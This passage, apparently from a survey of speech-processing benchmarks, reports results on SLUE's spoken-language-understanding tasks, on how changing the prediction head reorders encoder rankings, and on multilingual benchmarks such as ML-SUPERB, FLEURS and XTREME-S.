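Automatic matching can pair a question with a passage that mentions the answer but doesn't answer the question. Human annotators therefore picked out 408 test pairs in which the passage gives enough information to answer. With correct transcripts, DeBERTa scored 62.3 on the full test set and 70.3 on those 408 pairs, so flawed pairs probably account for some of the errors on the full set.

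**Summaries.** The system has to write a title and a short abstract for a TED talk. The talks average almost 12 minutes and 1,757 words, and the reference summaries average 61 words. The main metric is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the summary shares with the reference in the same order. Another metric, BERTScore, compares the two texts using vectors from a language model.

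**Time boundaries of names.** The system has to find when each entity in the Parliament speeches starts and ends, which is useful for tasks such as bleeping out private details. The reference times come from the Montreal Forced Aligner, a program that matches a known transcript to its audio. Pasad and the other developers checked 372 entity phrases by hand and found 51 misplaced. Correcting them changed the systems' scores by less than 3%, so the automatic times are good enough to compare systems. There is no training set, so the developers reused their entity recognizers and took the times from the steps at which the recognizers output the characters.

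| Task | Metric | Correct transcript | Best pipeline | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue acts | Macro F1 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 57.9 |
| Question answering | Frame-F1 | 62.3 | 43.3 | 21.8 |
| Summaries | ROUGE-L | 19.3 | 18.6 | 16.3 |
| Time boundaries of names | Frame-F1 | 89.0 | 74.1 | 56.3 |

Pipelines performed best on all four tasks. The end-to-end question-answering system had the hardest job because it converted the audio into a string of cluster numbers and passed them to a text model, which had to learn to read them as if they were words. The 2022 summarization system was also at a disadvantage because it could process only the first ten minutes of a talk.

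When predicting time boundaries on the development set, the end-to-end system marked too little speech, with a precision of 81.0% and a recall of 51.7%. The pipeline with the same encoder marked too much, with a precision of 57.8% and a recall of 78.8%. The pipeline is the better choice for removing private details, because missing a name does more harm than bleeping out a little extra speech.

The summarization results are hard to interpret without human scores. Even with a perfect transcript, the text model's summaries share little wording with the references, and nobody knows how a person's summary would score. The end-to-end system has a higher BERTScore (84.0) than the system given correct transcripts (83.8), although its summaries are often garbled. For a talk by the activist Ai-jen Poo, the end-to-end system named the speaker as Juan Enriquez, and one pipeline named Ameera Al-Sabouni.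 Only 6.6% of the names in the reference summaries appeared in the end-to-end system's output. Speakers rarely introduce themselves, so some of these names may not be in the audio.

Shon and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that they collected no human scores for any of the new tasks. They also do not know how much each task should benefit from the audio beyond the words. All six tasks are in English, although the Parliament recordings exist in many languages.

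### What recognition errors explain

To see how much a better recognizer would help, Shon and colleagues ran the Phase 2 pipelines with more than 20 public recognizers, keeping each task's text model fixed. The correlation between word error rate and task score was −0.9 for dialogue acts and summaries and −0.89 for question answering, so pipelines with fewer recognition errors almost always did better.

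A correlation of −0.9 shows how consistent the relationship is but not how steep, as the individual results for dialogue acts and summaries illustrate.

| Recognizer | Dialogue acts: word error rate | Dialogue acts: F1 | Summaries: word error rate | Summaries: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 0 | 72.3 | 0 | 19.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, with further training | 2.1 | 70.7 | 34.4 | 16.8 |
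| Best model from NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit | 4.8 | 69.1 | 23.4 | 17.5 |
| Whisper | 8.1 | 65.8 | 12.0 | 18.2 |

Each extra wrong word per hundred lowers the dialogue act score by about 0.8 points, or 1%, but lowers the summary score by only about 0.4%. A summary draws on a whole talk, so a misheard sentence matters less, while a dialogue act may depend on a single short utterance.

The correlations also omit details that matter when choosing a recognizer. In question answering, errors in the passage mattered much more than errors in the question. A recognizer fine-tuned on the task's recordings reached a frame-F1 of 39.6, compared with 43.3 for an off-the-shelf NeMo model. Whisper, which did well on the TED talks, scored only 32.7.

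The pattern did not hold for time boundaries, where the most accurate recognizers did best but word error rate was a poor predictor of the score overall. Recognizers are trained without data on when each letter occurs, so some output letters early and others late. The developers had to shift each recognizer's times by a fixed amount, from 0.26 seconds earlier to 0.30 seconds later. Word error rate predicted the score much better among recognizers of the same design.

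All these correlations are for pipelines. They show that a pipeline can improve when its recognizer does, but not whether an end-to-end system would do better still.

### End-to-end systems catch up on entities

In the 2021 comparison, the pipelines had a large text model, while the end-to-end systems had almost nothing equivalent. Pasad tested whether extra data could close the gap, using existing systems to label entities in another 100 hours of Parliament speech. The table shows entity F1 on the development set with wav2vec 2.0 Base, using the best method for each kind of data.

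| Extra data | Pipeline | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 68.1 |
| Text only | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| Speech only | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Speech with transcripts | 75.6 | 79.2 |

In the last row, a text model marked the entities in the correct transcripts, and the end-to-end system learned to produce the marked text from the audio. The system could thus learn from the text model without needing a transcript at test time. With 500 hours of audio, it reached 82.2, close to the 86.0 of a text model given correct transcripts.

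In the speech-only row, the end-to-end system was trained on the improved pipeline's output and then beat it by 2.7 points. The pipelines were about 1.5 times as likely as the end-to-end systems to label something that was not an entity, and at least 3.5 times as likely to mark too long a phrase, such as "three years later" for "three years". Pasad does not know why the end-to-end systems make fewer of these mistakes. The text model made them even with correct transcripts, so recognition errors cannot fully explain them.

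Newer encoders also help. In Pasad's later experiments, a frozen WavLM Large with a larger head scored 69.7 on the test set without any language model, although its pretraining data included Parliament speech.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems replace the small heads with language models that receive audio directly. *SpeechLLM* (Yoo, Chandiramani and colleagues, 2025) connects Whisper's encoder to TinyLlama, a small language model. A thin adapter reduces the encoder's output from 1,500 vectors to 250 and converts them to the format that TinyLlama uses for words. TinyLlama then writes the transcript with the entities marked, or the transcript and the sentiment.

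Yoo and colleagues' best system had an entity F1 of 68.9 and a sentiment F1 of 65.9. The entity score is four points above the 2021 end-to-end baseline and slightly below the original pipeline. The sentiment score is about 16 points above that baseline and level with the pipeline. They call the entity score a new record, but Pasad's system with 100 hours of extra transcribed speech probably remains ahead. Her 79.2 is a development score, and her baseline scored about five points higher on that set than on the test set (68.1 against 63.4), but allowing for that difference still leaves a wide margin.

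The training stages show where the entity gains came from.

| Training of the Whisper Medium system | Entity F1 |
|---|---|
| SLUE data only | 62.0 |
| Speech recognition on LibriSpeech first | 64.3 |
| Then LibriSpeech with entity labels from GPT-4o | 65.0 |
| With an extra classifier during training | 65.8 |
| With light fine-tuning of TinyLlama | 68.9 |

The 960 hours of automatically labelled audiobooks added less than a point. Adapting the language model added about three points, though this step also includes a more thorough search for the best output. Audiobooks probably mention few of the institutions and laws that are common in Parliament speeches, which may be why Pasad's automatic labels on more Parliament speech helped much more.

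General speech-and-text models do poorly on SLUE without training for it. *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (Agrawal and Ganapathy, 2025) tested SALMONN, a 13-billion-parameter model, on three of the tasks. For the entity task, the model only had to list the types of entity in a sentence.

| SALMONN | Sentiment | Dialogue acts | Entity types |
|---|---|---|---|
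| No SLUE training, no examples in the prompt | 36.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| No SLUE training, best result with examples | 28.3 | 31.6 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the same task, best result | 64.7 | 52.6 | not tested |

Even after fine-tuning, the dialogue-act score is below the 57.9 of the much smaller end-to-end baseline from 2022. Agrawal and Ganapathy were mainly interested in tasks without labelled data. They fine-tuned SALMONN on sentiment while repeatedly shuffling the label definitions, so that "neutral" might mean approval in one batch and criticism in the next, and the model had to follow the definitions in the prompt. Its best score on dialogue acts, a task it had not trained on, was 47.0, compared with 24.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on sentiment. The method reached only 22.3 on entity types, so it is far from replacing labelled data.

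*Pardon?* (2026) reuses 1,000 of SLUE's question-answering items, masking the part of the audio that contains the answer. It then tests whether a spoken assistant notices that it cannot answer and asks for clarification.

In *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering*, Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter (2025) studied how much the sound of speech adds to the words, a question Phase 2 had left open. They trained end-to-end question-answering systems on three versions of the SLUE recordings. The first was unchanged. In the second, they flattened pitch and loudness, which leaves the words intelligible but sounds robotic. In the third, they removed everything above 300 hertz, which keeps the melody and rhythm but makes most words unrecognizable.

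| Training and test audio | Frame-F1 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33.3 |
| Flat pitch and loudness | 32.4 |
| Only frequencies below 300 hertz | 18.5 |
| White noise in place of the passages (test only) | about 6 |

The melody alone was enough to locate some answers, perhaps because speakers stress important phrases. But when the words were available, pitch and loudness added less than one point, which is within the variation between training runs. The flattened recordings kept their rhythm, so the experiment does not measure everything a transcript loses. The best result, 33.3, is well above the end-to-end baseline of 2022 but ten points below the best pipeline of that year. Chi and colleagues think models could make more use of the voice with better methods of combining it with the words.

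## How the prediction head changes the ranking

SUPERB ranks encoders by how well one small prediction head performs on top of each. An encoder can rank first because its vectors contain more information about the task, or because the information is in a form that this head can use. Checking whether the ranking stays the same with a different head helps separate the two explanations.

### Six encoders in three set-ups

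*On the Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models for Spoken Language Understanding* (Arora, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) runs this check on SLUE's tasks. Its benchmark, SLUE-PERB, uses each encoder in three ways, always with a weighted sum of the encoder's layers.

| Set-up | Encoder | Head | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light head | Frozen | One linear layer for sentiment and dialogue acts, two to four Conformer layers for most other tasks | Up to 12 million |
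| Large head | Frozen | 12 Conformer layers and a 6-layer Transformer decoder | About 32 million, or 114 million for dialogue acts |
| Fine-tuning | Trained with the head | Same as the light head | Mostly just over 300 million |

A Conformer layer is a Transformer layer with an added convolution. The Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM are self-supervised encoders. Whisper Medium and OWSM, an open reproduction of Whisper trained on 180,000 hours of public data, are supervised. The sixth encoder is much smaller and comes from a system already trained on an understanding task with labelled speech. The table shows F1 on the test sets.

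| Encoder | Sentiment, light head | Sentiment, large head | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Dialogue acts, light head | Dialogue acts, large head | Dialogue acts, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 40.6 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 71.3 |
| HuBERT | 41.0 | 52.2 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| WavLM | 43.3 | 52.0 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 67.4 | 71.5 |
| Whisper | 49.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 69.8 |
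| OWSM | 47.2 | 52.8 | 47.8 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 72.1 |
| Small understanding encoder | 36.4 | 49.7 | 46.1 | 54.4 | 66.3 | 68.7 |

On sentiment, Whisper leads wav2vec 2.0 by nine points with the light head. With the large head, wav2vec 2.0 moves from fifth place to first and leads Whisper by 2.3 points. On dialogue acts, HuBERT comes last with a frozen encoder and a light head, 18.3 points behind OWSM. After fine-tuning, HuBERT comes first, 0.6 points ahead of OWSM.

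A lead of 0.6 points is weak evidence, and on the development set OWSM stays ahead of HuBERT after fine-tuning (76.8 against 73.8). The sentiment reversal also appears on the development set, but with a lead of only 1.3 points. The evidence that the gaps narrow is much stronger. Replacing the light head with the large one reduces the gap between the best and worst encoders from 13.2 to 3.6 points on sentiment and from 18.3 to 3.6 on dialogue acts.

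Some of the improvement may come from training on transcripts rather than from the size of the head. In the sentiment and dialogue-act tasks, the large head learns to write the label followed by the transcript, while the light head learns only the label.

A larger head does not narrow the gaps between models on every task. WavLM is best at named-entity recognition in all three set-ups, and it leads the runner-up by 3.7 points with the large head, compared with 1.4 with the light one.

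### Supervised and self-supervised encoders

Whisper and OWSM learned from speech paired with text, which might help with tasks about meaning. With light heads, they led on sentiment and dialogue acts, but WavLM was best at named entities and question answering. WavLM also transcribed better than Whisper, with word error rates of 10.4% against 12.5% on Parliament speeches and 14.1% against 15.0% on interviews. Its pretraining on Parliament speech may have helped with the Parliament speeches.

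Arora and colleagues suggest that supervised models store some learned information in their decoders, which SLUE-PERB discards. The benchmark therefore compares complete self-supervised models with only the encoders of Whisper and OWSM.

Whisper scored close to zero on question answering, with 0.1 using the light head and 1.6 using the large one. Its encoder accepts at most 30 seconds of audio, while the spoken passages last about 40. Arora and colleagues replaced the component that marks positions in time to let the encoder accept longer input, but it still failed. OWSM was also trained on 30-second pieces and scored 14.0, so the length limit cannot fully explain Whisper's result.

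Fine-tuning hurt the supervised encoders on some tasks. Whisper's score for the time boundaries of names fell from 71.8 to 56.6, possibly because fine-tuning trained so many parameters on so little data. Pasad, who co-authored the study, concludes that supervised encoders are not necessarily better than self-supervised ones, and that any advantage is small.

### Which ranking matters depends on the budget

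For someone who can use only a frozen encoder and a light head, the choice of encoder matters most, and a SUPERB-style ranking matches their situation well. Someone who can train a larger head has more freedom to choose an encoder for other reasons, such as speed.

The large head gave the best results on most tasks and requires training about a tenth as many parameters as fine-tuning, but it makes the system more than 2.5 times slower to run. Arora and colleagues therefore recommend it where speed is unimportant, and fine-tuning with a light head where users are waiting for an answer. They did not fine-tune encoders for question answering or summarization because it would have taken too much computing time.

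### Changing the head on standard tasks

In *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023), Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues had already tested the effect on more familiar tasks. They froze nine encoders: DistilHuBERT and two sizes each of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Data2vec. For each task they trained one head modelled on SUPERB's and one with a different design. To check their set-up, they compared their results with the SUPERB leaderboard on the two tasks they had copied exactly, and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.97.

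The table gives the average score of the nine encoders with each head, and Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. Scores are error rates for speech recognition and speaker verification, and accuracies for the last two tasks.

| Task | First head | Second head | Average, first head | Average, second head | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, LibriSpeech | BLSTM | Conformer | 5.8 | 6.5 | 0.97 |
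| Speech recognition, spontaneous English | BLSTM | ContextNet (convolutional) | 34.2 | 32.4 | 0.56 |
| Speech recognition, Welsh | BLSTM | Two dense layers | 50.6 | 74.5 | 0.62 |
| Speech recognition, Basque | BLSTM | Two dense layers | 44.7 | 69.5 | 0.15 |
| Speaker verification | x-vector | ECAPA-TDNN | 5.2 | 2.8 | 0.75 |
| Emotion recognition | Linear | ECAPA-TDNN | 67.7 | 73.0 | 0.34 |
| Intent classification | Linear | BLSTM | 62.1 | 79.0 | 0.66 |

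ECAPA-TDNN, a newer speaker recognition network, can use the order of sounds and give more weight to the most informative moments, which a linear layer on averaged vectors cannot do. With ECAPA-TDNN as the prediction head, HuBERT Base rose from fourth to first in emotion recognition. On spontaneous English, WavLM Large rose from fourth with SUPERB's head to first with ContextNet, and its word error rate fell from 27.3% to 15.6%.

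Only the LibriSpeech ranking stayed the same when the prediction head changed, including with a third head. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that pretraining on audiobooks biases the encoders towards this dataset. If so, the ranking on the most widely reported speech recognition test is stable partly because that test is the most similar to the encoders' pretraining data.

The Basque result is weaker evidence than its low correlation suggests. The second head in that comparison has about 2 million parameters, against 40 million for the first, and it gets more than two thirds of the words wrong. The result shows that a poor head can greatly change a ranking, but it is not evidence about larger heads.

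### Why a larger head favours different encoders

Part of the explanation is that different heads use different encoder layers. For emotion recognition, a linear head puts nearly all the weight on one high layer, while ECAPA-TDNN spreads it across many. Zaiem and colleagues tested whether this matters by training each head with the layer weights the other had learned. ECAPA-TDNN averaged 68.6% over four encoders with the linear head's weights and 73.3% with its own. The linear head did equally well with either set. An encoder that holds emotional information in its lower layers therefore benefits from a head that can use them.

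A similar problem affects encoders for general audio. Ghaffari, Rauch and colleagues (2026) report in *BAT* that simple heads on frozen encoders produce a different ranking from fine-tuning on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. They narrowed the gap with a head that uses all the frozen layers through a learned gate.

Larger heads also narrow the gap between small and large encoders. In intent classification, the average difference between the Base and Large versions of an encoder fell from 14.2 points with a linear head to 3.3 with a BLSTM. In emotion recognition, every Large version beat its Base version with the linear head, but only WavLM Large did with ECAPA-TDNN.

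In *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking*, the first report of these experiments, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) argue that small prediction heads push developers towards needlessly large encoders. In speaker verification, DistilHuBERT with an ECAPA-TDNN head had an equal error rate of 2.85%, against 2.98% for WavLM Large with SUPERB's x-vector head, and needed less than a third of the computation. With ECAPA-TDNN, WavLM Large's error rate fell to 1.77%, but the much smaller WavLM Base+ matched it at 1.76%.

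### The case for small heads

The usual argument for a small head is that it can do little by itself, so the score reflects the encoder. Zaiem and colleagues checked this by also running both sets of heads on filterbank features.

| Task | Filterbanks, first head | Encoders, first head | Filterbanks, second head | Encoders, second head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification (error) | 9.3 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
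| Emotion recognition (accuracy) | 48.5 | 67.7 | 65.7 | 73.0 |
| Intent classification (accuracy) | 12.6 | 62.1 | 42.3 | 79.0 |

They point out that the encoders still outperform filterbanks on average, so a ranking with larger heads remains informative. But the figures also support the case for small heads, since the encoders' lead falls from 19 points to 7 in emotion recognition, and two of the nine encoders do worse than filterbanks in speaker verification. Scores with a larger head reflect more of what a finished system could achieve, which makes the encoder's own contribution harder to judge.

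Zaiem and colleagues found that larger heads coped better with unfamiliar recordings, contrary to the argument that a small head should do so because it has less capacity to memorize its training data. When they applied speaker verification systems trained on VoxCeleb to recordings of Chinese celebrities, the larger head had a lower error rate on speech (17.3% against 19.3%) and on pairs that included singing (34.5% against 40.7%). The emotion systems with the larger head also did better on two other collections, although accuracy on the non-English one was only 32%, compared with 21% for the linear head and 25% for guessing among four emotions.

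### Testing without a trained head

Removing the head does not fully avoid the problem, because the designer still has to choose a measure of similarity and, for speaker verification, how to combine the layers. Zaiem and colleagues tried ABX tests, which compare recordings directly and are used in the ZeroSpeech challenges, and compared the results with those for their larger heads. The rank correlation was 0.48 for speech recognition on spontaneous English and −0.02 for a similar test of speaker verification.

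*X-ARES* (Zhang, Dinkel and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences in ranking when it scored 13 audio encoders with a trained linear head and with k-nearest neighbours, which labels a recording by its closest matches in the training data. HuBERT fell from fourth place with the linear head to last with k-nearest neighbours, while WavLM rose from sixth to joint third. The change of method explains only part of this reordering, because the two rankings average scores over different sets of tasks, including music and everyday sounds, and only the linear-head average includes speech recognition.

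### Fine-tuning and language-model heads

Fine-tuning lets the encoder adapt to the head, but the result then depends on the fine-tuning recipe. *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning* compared eight recipes that differ in which layers feed the head and how much of the encoder stays frozen. Fine-tuning the whole encoder for speaker identification, with the last layer feeding the head, gave 68.3% for HuBERT Base and 11.4% for WavLM Base. When the head used the fourth layer from the end instead, HuBERT Base fell to 0.06% and WavLM Base rose to 72.4%.

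Even the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, can determine whether training succeeds. With the second recipe, HuBERT Base failed on two seeds and reached 83.0% on a third. The team took its training settings from SUPERB's recipes, which were designed for frozen encoders, and did not search for a learning rate for each encoder. Careful tuning might prevent many of these failures, but it would add to the roughly 10,000 GPU hours the study already took.

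Some recent evaluations use a language model as the head. *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge for Large Audio Language Models* (Dinkel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose organizers connected each frozen encoder to SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter language model. They trained the connection and lightly adapted the language model, which then generated labels, transcripts or descriptions as text.

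The top three teams in classification all built on encoders previously trained together with a language model. Dinkel and colleagues conclude that such joint training is the most effective way to make a general-purpose audio encoder. But the competition used only one kind of head, so its results cannot show whether these encoders are better in general or only better prepared for a language model. Rankings also varied by task, even with the same kind of head. Team WaWu, which combined Whisper with WavLM Base+, came 13th in classification and second in transcription and description.

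### The cost of testing several heads

SUPERB's developers accept the criticism. In their 2024 evaluation, Yang and colleagues advise against ranking encoders whose scores are very close. They write that it would be more thorough to train several heads per task and report the best or average result, or to fine-tune every encoder with a linear head, but they call both "computationally infeasible".

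Comparing prediction heads on SUPERB takes a lot of computation because each head requires more than 3,200 training runs to search seven learning rates for 33 encoders on the 14 tasks that need one. SUPERB also planned tracks in which entrants could choose their own heads, which would have divided this work among them, but nobody had submitted a model to those tracks by August 2023. Comparing heads is more feasible with fewer tasks, and ML-SUPERB 2.0 later compared them across many languages.

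Yang and colleagues propose combining these solutions with training on few examples. Such training takes less time and can separate encoders that score almost the same with full data. However, their published few-example tests kept SUPERB's usual heads, so they do not show whether the ranking would stay the same with different heads. Small training sets may also favour small heads, because a large head has more parameters to fit. A ranking based on few examples might therefore not hold for users with plenty of labelled speech.

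## ML-SUPERB: from 143 languages to more than 200 language varieties

The Multilingual Speech processing Universal PERformance Benchmark (ML-SUPERB) extends SUPERB's method beyond English. Shi, Berrebbi and colleagues (2023) kept the frozen encoder, the weighted sum of layers and the small prediction head. ML-SUPERB covers 143 languages, from widely spoken ones to endangered ones such as Totonac in Mexico. It tests only speech recognition and language identification, not whether an encoder captures voice, emotion or meaning in these languages.

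*The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a later round, also left out spoken language understanding because including it would have excluded many languages with little data.

### Ten minutes or one hour of training speech

Shi and colleagues drew on 13 openly licensed collections, including audiobooks, European Parliament speeches and sentences read aloud by volunteers. Some languages appear in several collections, so 123 of the languages give 240 language-dataset pairs. For each pair, the team randomly picked ten minutes of speech for training, ten for development and ten for testing. They also made a one-hour training set that includes the ten-minute one. The one-hour sets total 222 hours, about half of what SUPERB uses for its translation task alone.

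The other 20 languages have only five training utterances each, so results on them show how well a system handles a language with almost no transcribed speech.

| Task | What the head has to do | Languages | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition in one language | Transcribe a single language after training on one dataset | 9 | Character error rate (phone error rate for Japanese and Mandarin) |
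| Recognition in all languages | Transcribe any language with no hint about which one it is | 143 | Character error rate |
| Language identification | Name the language | 123 | Accuracy |
| Both together | Write a label for the language, then the transcript | 143 | Accuracy and character error rate |

In the one-language task, each head is tested on every dataset for its language, so a head trained on Parliament speeches also has to transcribe other kinds of speech. Shi and colleagues excluded the five-utterance languages from language identification because they considered them too hard to identify with so few examples.

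The prediction head first halves the number of vectors per second, then runs two Transformer layers and outputs characters with CTC. It has about six million trainable parameters. Every encoder gets the same settings, including a learning rate of 1e-4, whereas SUPERB tuned the rate for each encoder. A full evaluation takes up to three days on four consumer graphics cards.

Shi and colleagues had two other reasons for using small training sets. Larger ones might let every good encoder reach a nearly perfect score, and earlier work had shown that self-supervised models give reasonable results with ten minutes of transcribed speech.

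### XLS-R and the value of many languages

The table shows results for seven inputs with one hour of training speech. The recognition columns give error rates, and the last column gives accuracy.

| Encoder | Pretraining hours | Pretraining languages | One language ↓ | All languages ↓ | Five-utterance languages ↓ | Language identification ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filterbanks | – | – | 63.7 | 59.3 | 57.4 | 9.3 |
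| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 60,000 | 1 | 35.4 | 35.7 | 43.9 | 8.0 |
| XLSR-53 | 56,000 | 53 | 34.9 | 26.9 | 40.6 | 87.1 |
| XLS-R | 400,000 | 128 | 30.6 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 87.9 |
| HuBERT Base | 1,000 | 1 | 35.3 | 31.4 | 42.7 | 86.1 |
| HuBERT Large | 60,000 | 1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 43.5 | 64.1 |
| mHuBERT Base | 14,000 | 3 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 43.6 | 72.5 |

XLS-R, which ML-SUPERB lists as XLSR-128, was the best model overall at both training sizes. It uses the wav2vec 2.0 design and comes in versions of up to two billion parameters. According to *XLS-R* (2021), the model made 14 to 34% fewer recognition errors than the best earlier models on four multilingual collections. ML-SUPERB tested the version with 317 million parameters.

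With an hour of training speech per ordinary language, even XLS-R got 22.0% of characters wrong in those languages and 39.3% in languages with five training utterances. With ten minutes, the error rates were 29.2% and 40.9%. The longer training speech therefore cut errors in ordinary languages by a quarter. The five-utterance languages hardly improved because their own training data stayed the same, and more speech in other languages helped them little.

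The best evidence for multilingual pretraining is the comparison between wav2vec 2.0 Large and XLSR-53, which was pretrained on 53 languages and had already beaten wav2vec 2.0 Large on SUPERB's Spanish, Mandarin and Arabic tests. In the all-languages task, XLSR-53 had an error rate of 26.9%, against 35.7% for wav2vec 2.0 Large. XLS-R did better still, but it was pretrained on more languages and seven times as much speech as XLSR-53.

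A later study of fake-speech detection suggests that adding pretraining languages eventually stops helping. *Is Broader Better?* (2026) compared four wav2vec 2.0-family encoders of about 315 million parameters each, pretrained on 1, 53, 128 and 1,406 languages. On recordings unlike the training data, errors were lowest with the 128-language XLS-R and rose again with 1,406 languages. The encoders also differed in hours of pretraining speech, and the result may not carry over to transcription.

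Adding a few languages did not reliably help either. mHuBERT Base was trained on English, Spanish and French, with 14 times as much speech as the English-only HuBERT Base. It was better at monolingual recognition, but HuBERT Base had a lower error rate in multilingual recognition (31.4% against 33.4%) and higher accuracy in language identification (86.1% against 72.5%).

HuBERT Base also beat HuBERT Large in the all-languages task, although HuBERT Large does better on almost every SUPERB task. Shi and colleagues suspect that large English-only models generalize less well to other languages, because the Large and Base models had similar training losses.

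The language identification scores are the least reliable. XLSR-53 scored 6.6% with ten minutes of training speech per dataset and 87.1% with an hour. With the same increase, wav2vec 2.0 Large fell from 30.9% to 8.0%, which is below filterbanks. Yet when the head had to identify the language and transcribe the speech together, wav2vec 2.0 Large identified 78.2% of recordings correctly. Its vectors therefore contain information about the language, and the 8.0% probably reflects a failed training run. The fixed learning rate may be the cause, though Shi and colleagues did not test this. Such failures also lower a model's combined score, which averages the four tasks.

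### FLEURS and XTREME-S

*XTREME-S* (Conneau, Bapna and colleagues, 2022), an earlier multilingual benchmark, has more tasks than ML-SUPERB but covers fewer languages. It uses datasets in 102 languages for four kinds of task.

| Task | Data | Languages | Training hours | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | FLEURS, read Wikipedia sentences | 102 | 999 | Character error rate |
| Speech recognition | Audiobooks | 8 | 80 | Word error rate |
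| Speech recognition | European Parliament speeches | 14 | 1,300 | Word error rate |
| Translation into English | CoVoST 2, read sentences | 21 | 566 | BLEU |
| Language identification | FLEURS | 102 | 999 | Accuracy |
| Intent classification | Questions to a bank | 14 | 2 | Accuracy |
| Finding the matching text (optional) | FLEURS | 5 | 49 | Precision of the top result |

XTREME-S is designed for fine-tuning the encoder, usually on all of a dataset's languages at once. Frozen encoders need far less computing, so Shi and colleagues could compare a dozen models in four settings, while the XTREME-S paper has complete recognition, translation and classification results for only two models. ML-SUPERB also uses much less training speech, at most an hour per dataset, compared with about ten hours per language in FLEURS, which is part of XTREME-S.

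XLS-R with 300 million parameters reached 30.6 BLEU when translating from languages with plenty of labelled data but only 5.1 from those with little. The version with two billion parameters reached 36.1 and 15.1 respectively. Model size thus mattered most for translation from the languages with the least data, an effect that a recognition benchmark could not measure.

FLEURS is also a benchmark in its own right. Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022) built it from about 2,000 English Wikipedia sentences that human translators had already put into 101 other languages. They asked three native speakers of each language to read each sentence aloud, and other workers rejected recordings that did not match the text. In the first release, about 21.5% of the sentences had no valid recording.

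Each numbered sentence means the same in every language, so differences between languages cannot come from the topics people talk about. The speech is easier than most real speech because the speakers read prepared sentences.

The baseline encoder has 600 million parameters and trained on 429,000 hours of unlabelled speech. After fine-tuning, its results varied widely by region.

| Region | Languages | Character error rate ↓ | Language identification ↑ |
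|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 25 | 10.7 | 85.3 |
| Eastern Europe | 16 | 9.9 | 78.4 |
| Central Asia, Middle East, North Africa | 12 | 14.5 | 72.9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 20 | 15.6 | 59.1 |
| South Asia | 14 | 17.4 | 52.0 |
| South-East Asia | 11 | 14.7 | 65.7 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 4 | 24.6 | 89.7 |
| All | 102 | 14.1 | 71.4 |

The team thinks the European results are better partly because most of the unlabelled speech came from Europe. The East Asian error rate is hard to compare with the others. Chinese and Japanese have thousands of characters, many of which sound the same, so a system can recognise every sound correctly and still write the wrong character.

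The pretraining speech covered 54 of the 102 languages, and many of the other 48 had above-average error rates. But Malayalam, Kannada, Gujarati and Nepali, which were among those 48, did well, possibly because the pretraining speech included other Indian languages.

Urdu caused most of the substitution errors in South Asia. It sounds much like Hindi, and the system often wrote it in Hindi's script, Devanagari, instead of Urdu's own. Nearly every character then counts as wrong, even if the system recognized the words.

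### The 2023 challenge

Soon after ML-SUPERB's release, the organizers turned it into a competition where other researchers could submit encoders, or recordings in languages the benchmark lacked. *Findings of the 2023 ML-SUPERB Challenge* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 12 encoders and eight submissions of language data. Together with recordings from the organizers, the new data comprised 54 datasets in 45 languages and brought the benchmark's total to 154 languages.

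The organizers kept the new data hidden from the entrants and made it harder than the public benchmark, which is mostly read speech. They themselves added telephone and other conversations and singing. They also tested MMS (Massively Multilingual Speech), a family of encoders from Meta trained on 491,000 hours of speech in 1,406 languages. The table shows results with one hour of training speech per dataset, and its error rates are for recognition in all languages.

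| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Public error ↓ | Hidden error ↓ | Public language identification ↑ | Hidden language identification ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS-1B | 965 | 18.1 | 37.4 | 86.1 | 65.4 |
| MMS-300M | 317 | 24.0 | 42.2 | 84.3 | 45.3 |
| XLS-R | 317 | 22.0 | 39.0 | 87.9 | 70.2 |
| NWHC1 | 317 | 21.5 | 38.9 | 87.4 | 69.4 |
| CV-HuBERT Base | 95 | 27.5 | 43.7 | 84.0 | 68.9 |
| WavLabLM Base | 95 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 56.5 | 58.2 |
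| WavLabLM Large | 317 | 31.9 | 55.5 | 81.1 | 61.6 |

Every encoder in the table had a higher error rate on the hidden data, and the rate roughly doubled for the two strongest recognizers. The hidden data differ in both language and type of speech, so the table cannot show how much of the increase comes from conversation and singing.

Shi and colleagues conclude that scaling up models is not the only way to improve multilingual speech recognition. One of their examples is CV-HuBERT Base, which was trained on 13,000 hours of speech in 92 languages and beat MMS-300M overall on the hidden data with one hour of training speech. But it made more recognition errors than MMS-300M (43.7% against 42.2%), and its overall lead came largely from language identification, the task with the most erratic results.

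The other example is WavLabLM, which applies WavLM's training on noisy mixtures to 136 languages. Its Base version beat the Large versions on the hidden data but lost to them on the public data. The largest encoder, MMS-1B, came first on three of the four leaderboards (public and hidden, with ten minutes or one hour). The evidence therefore supports the weaker conclusion that larger encoders usually, but not always, perform better.

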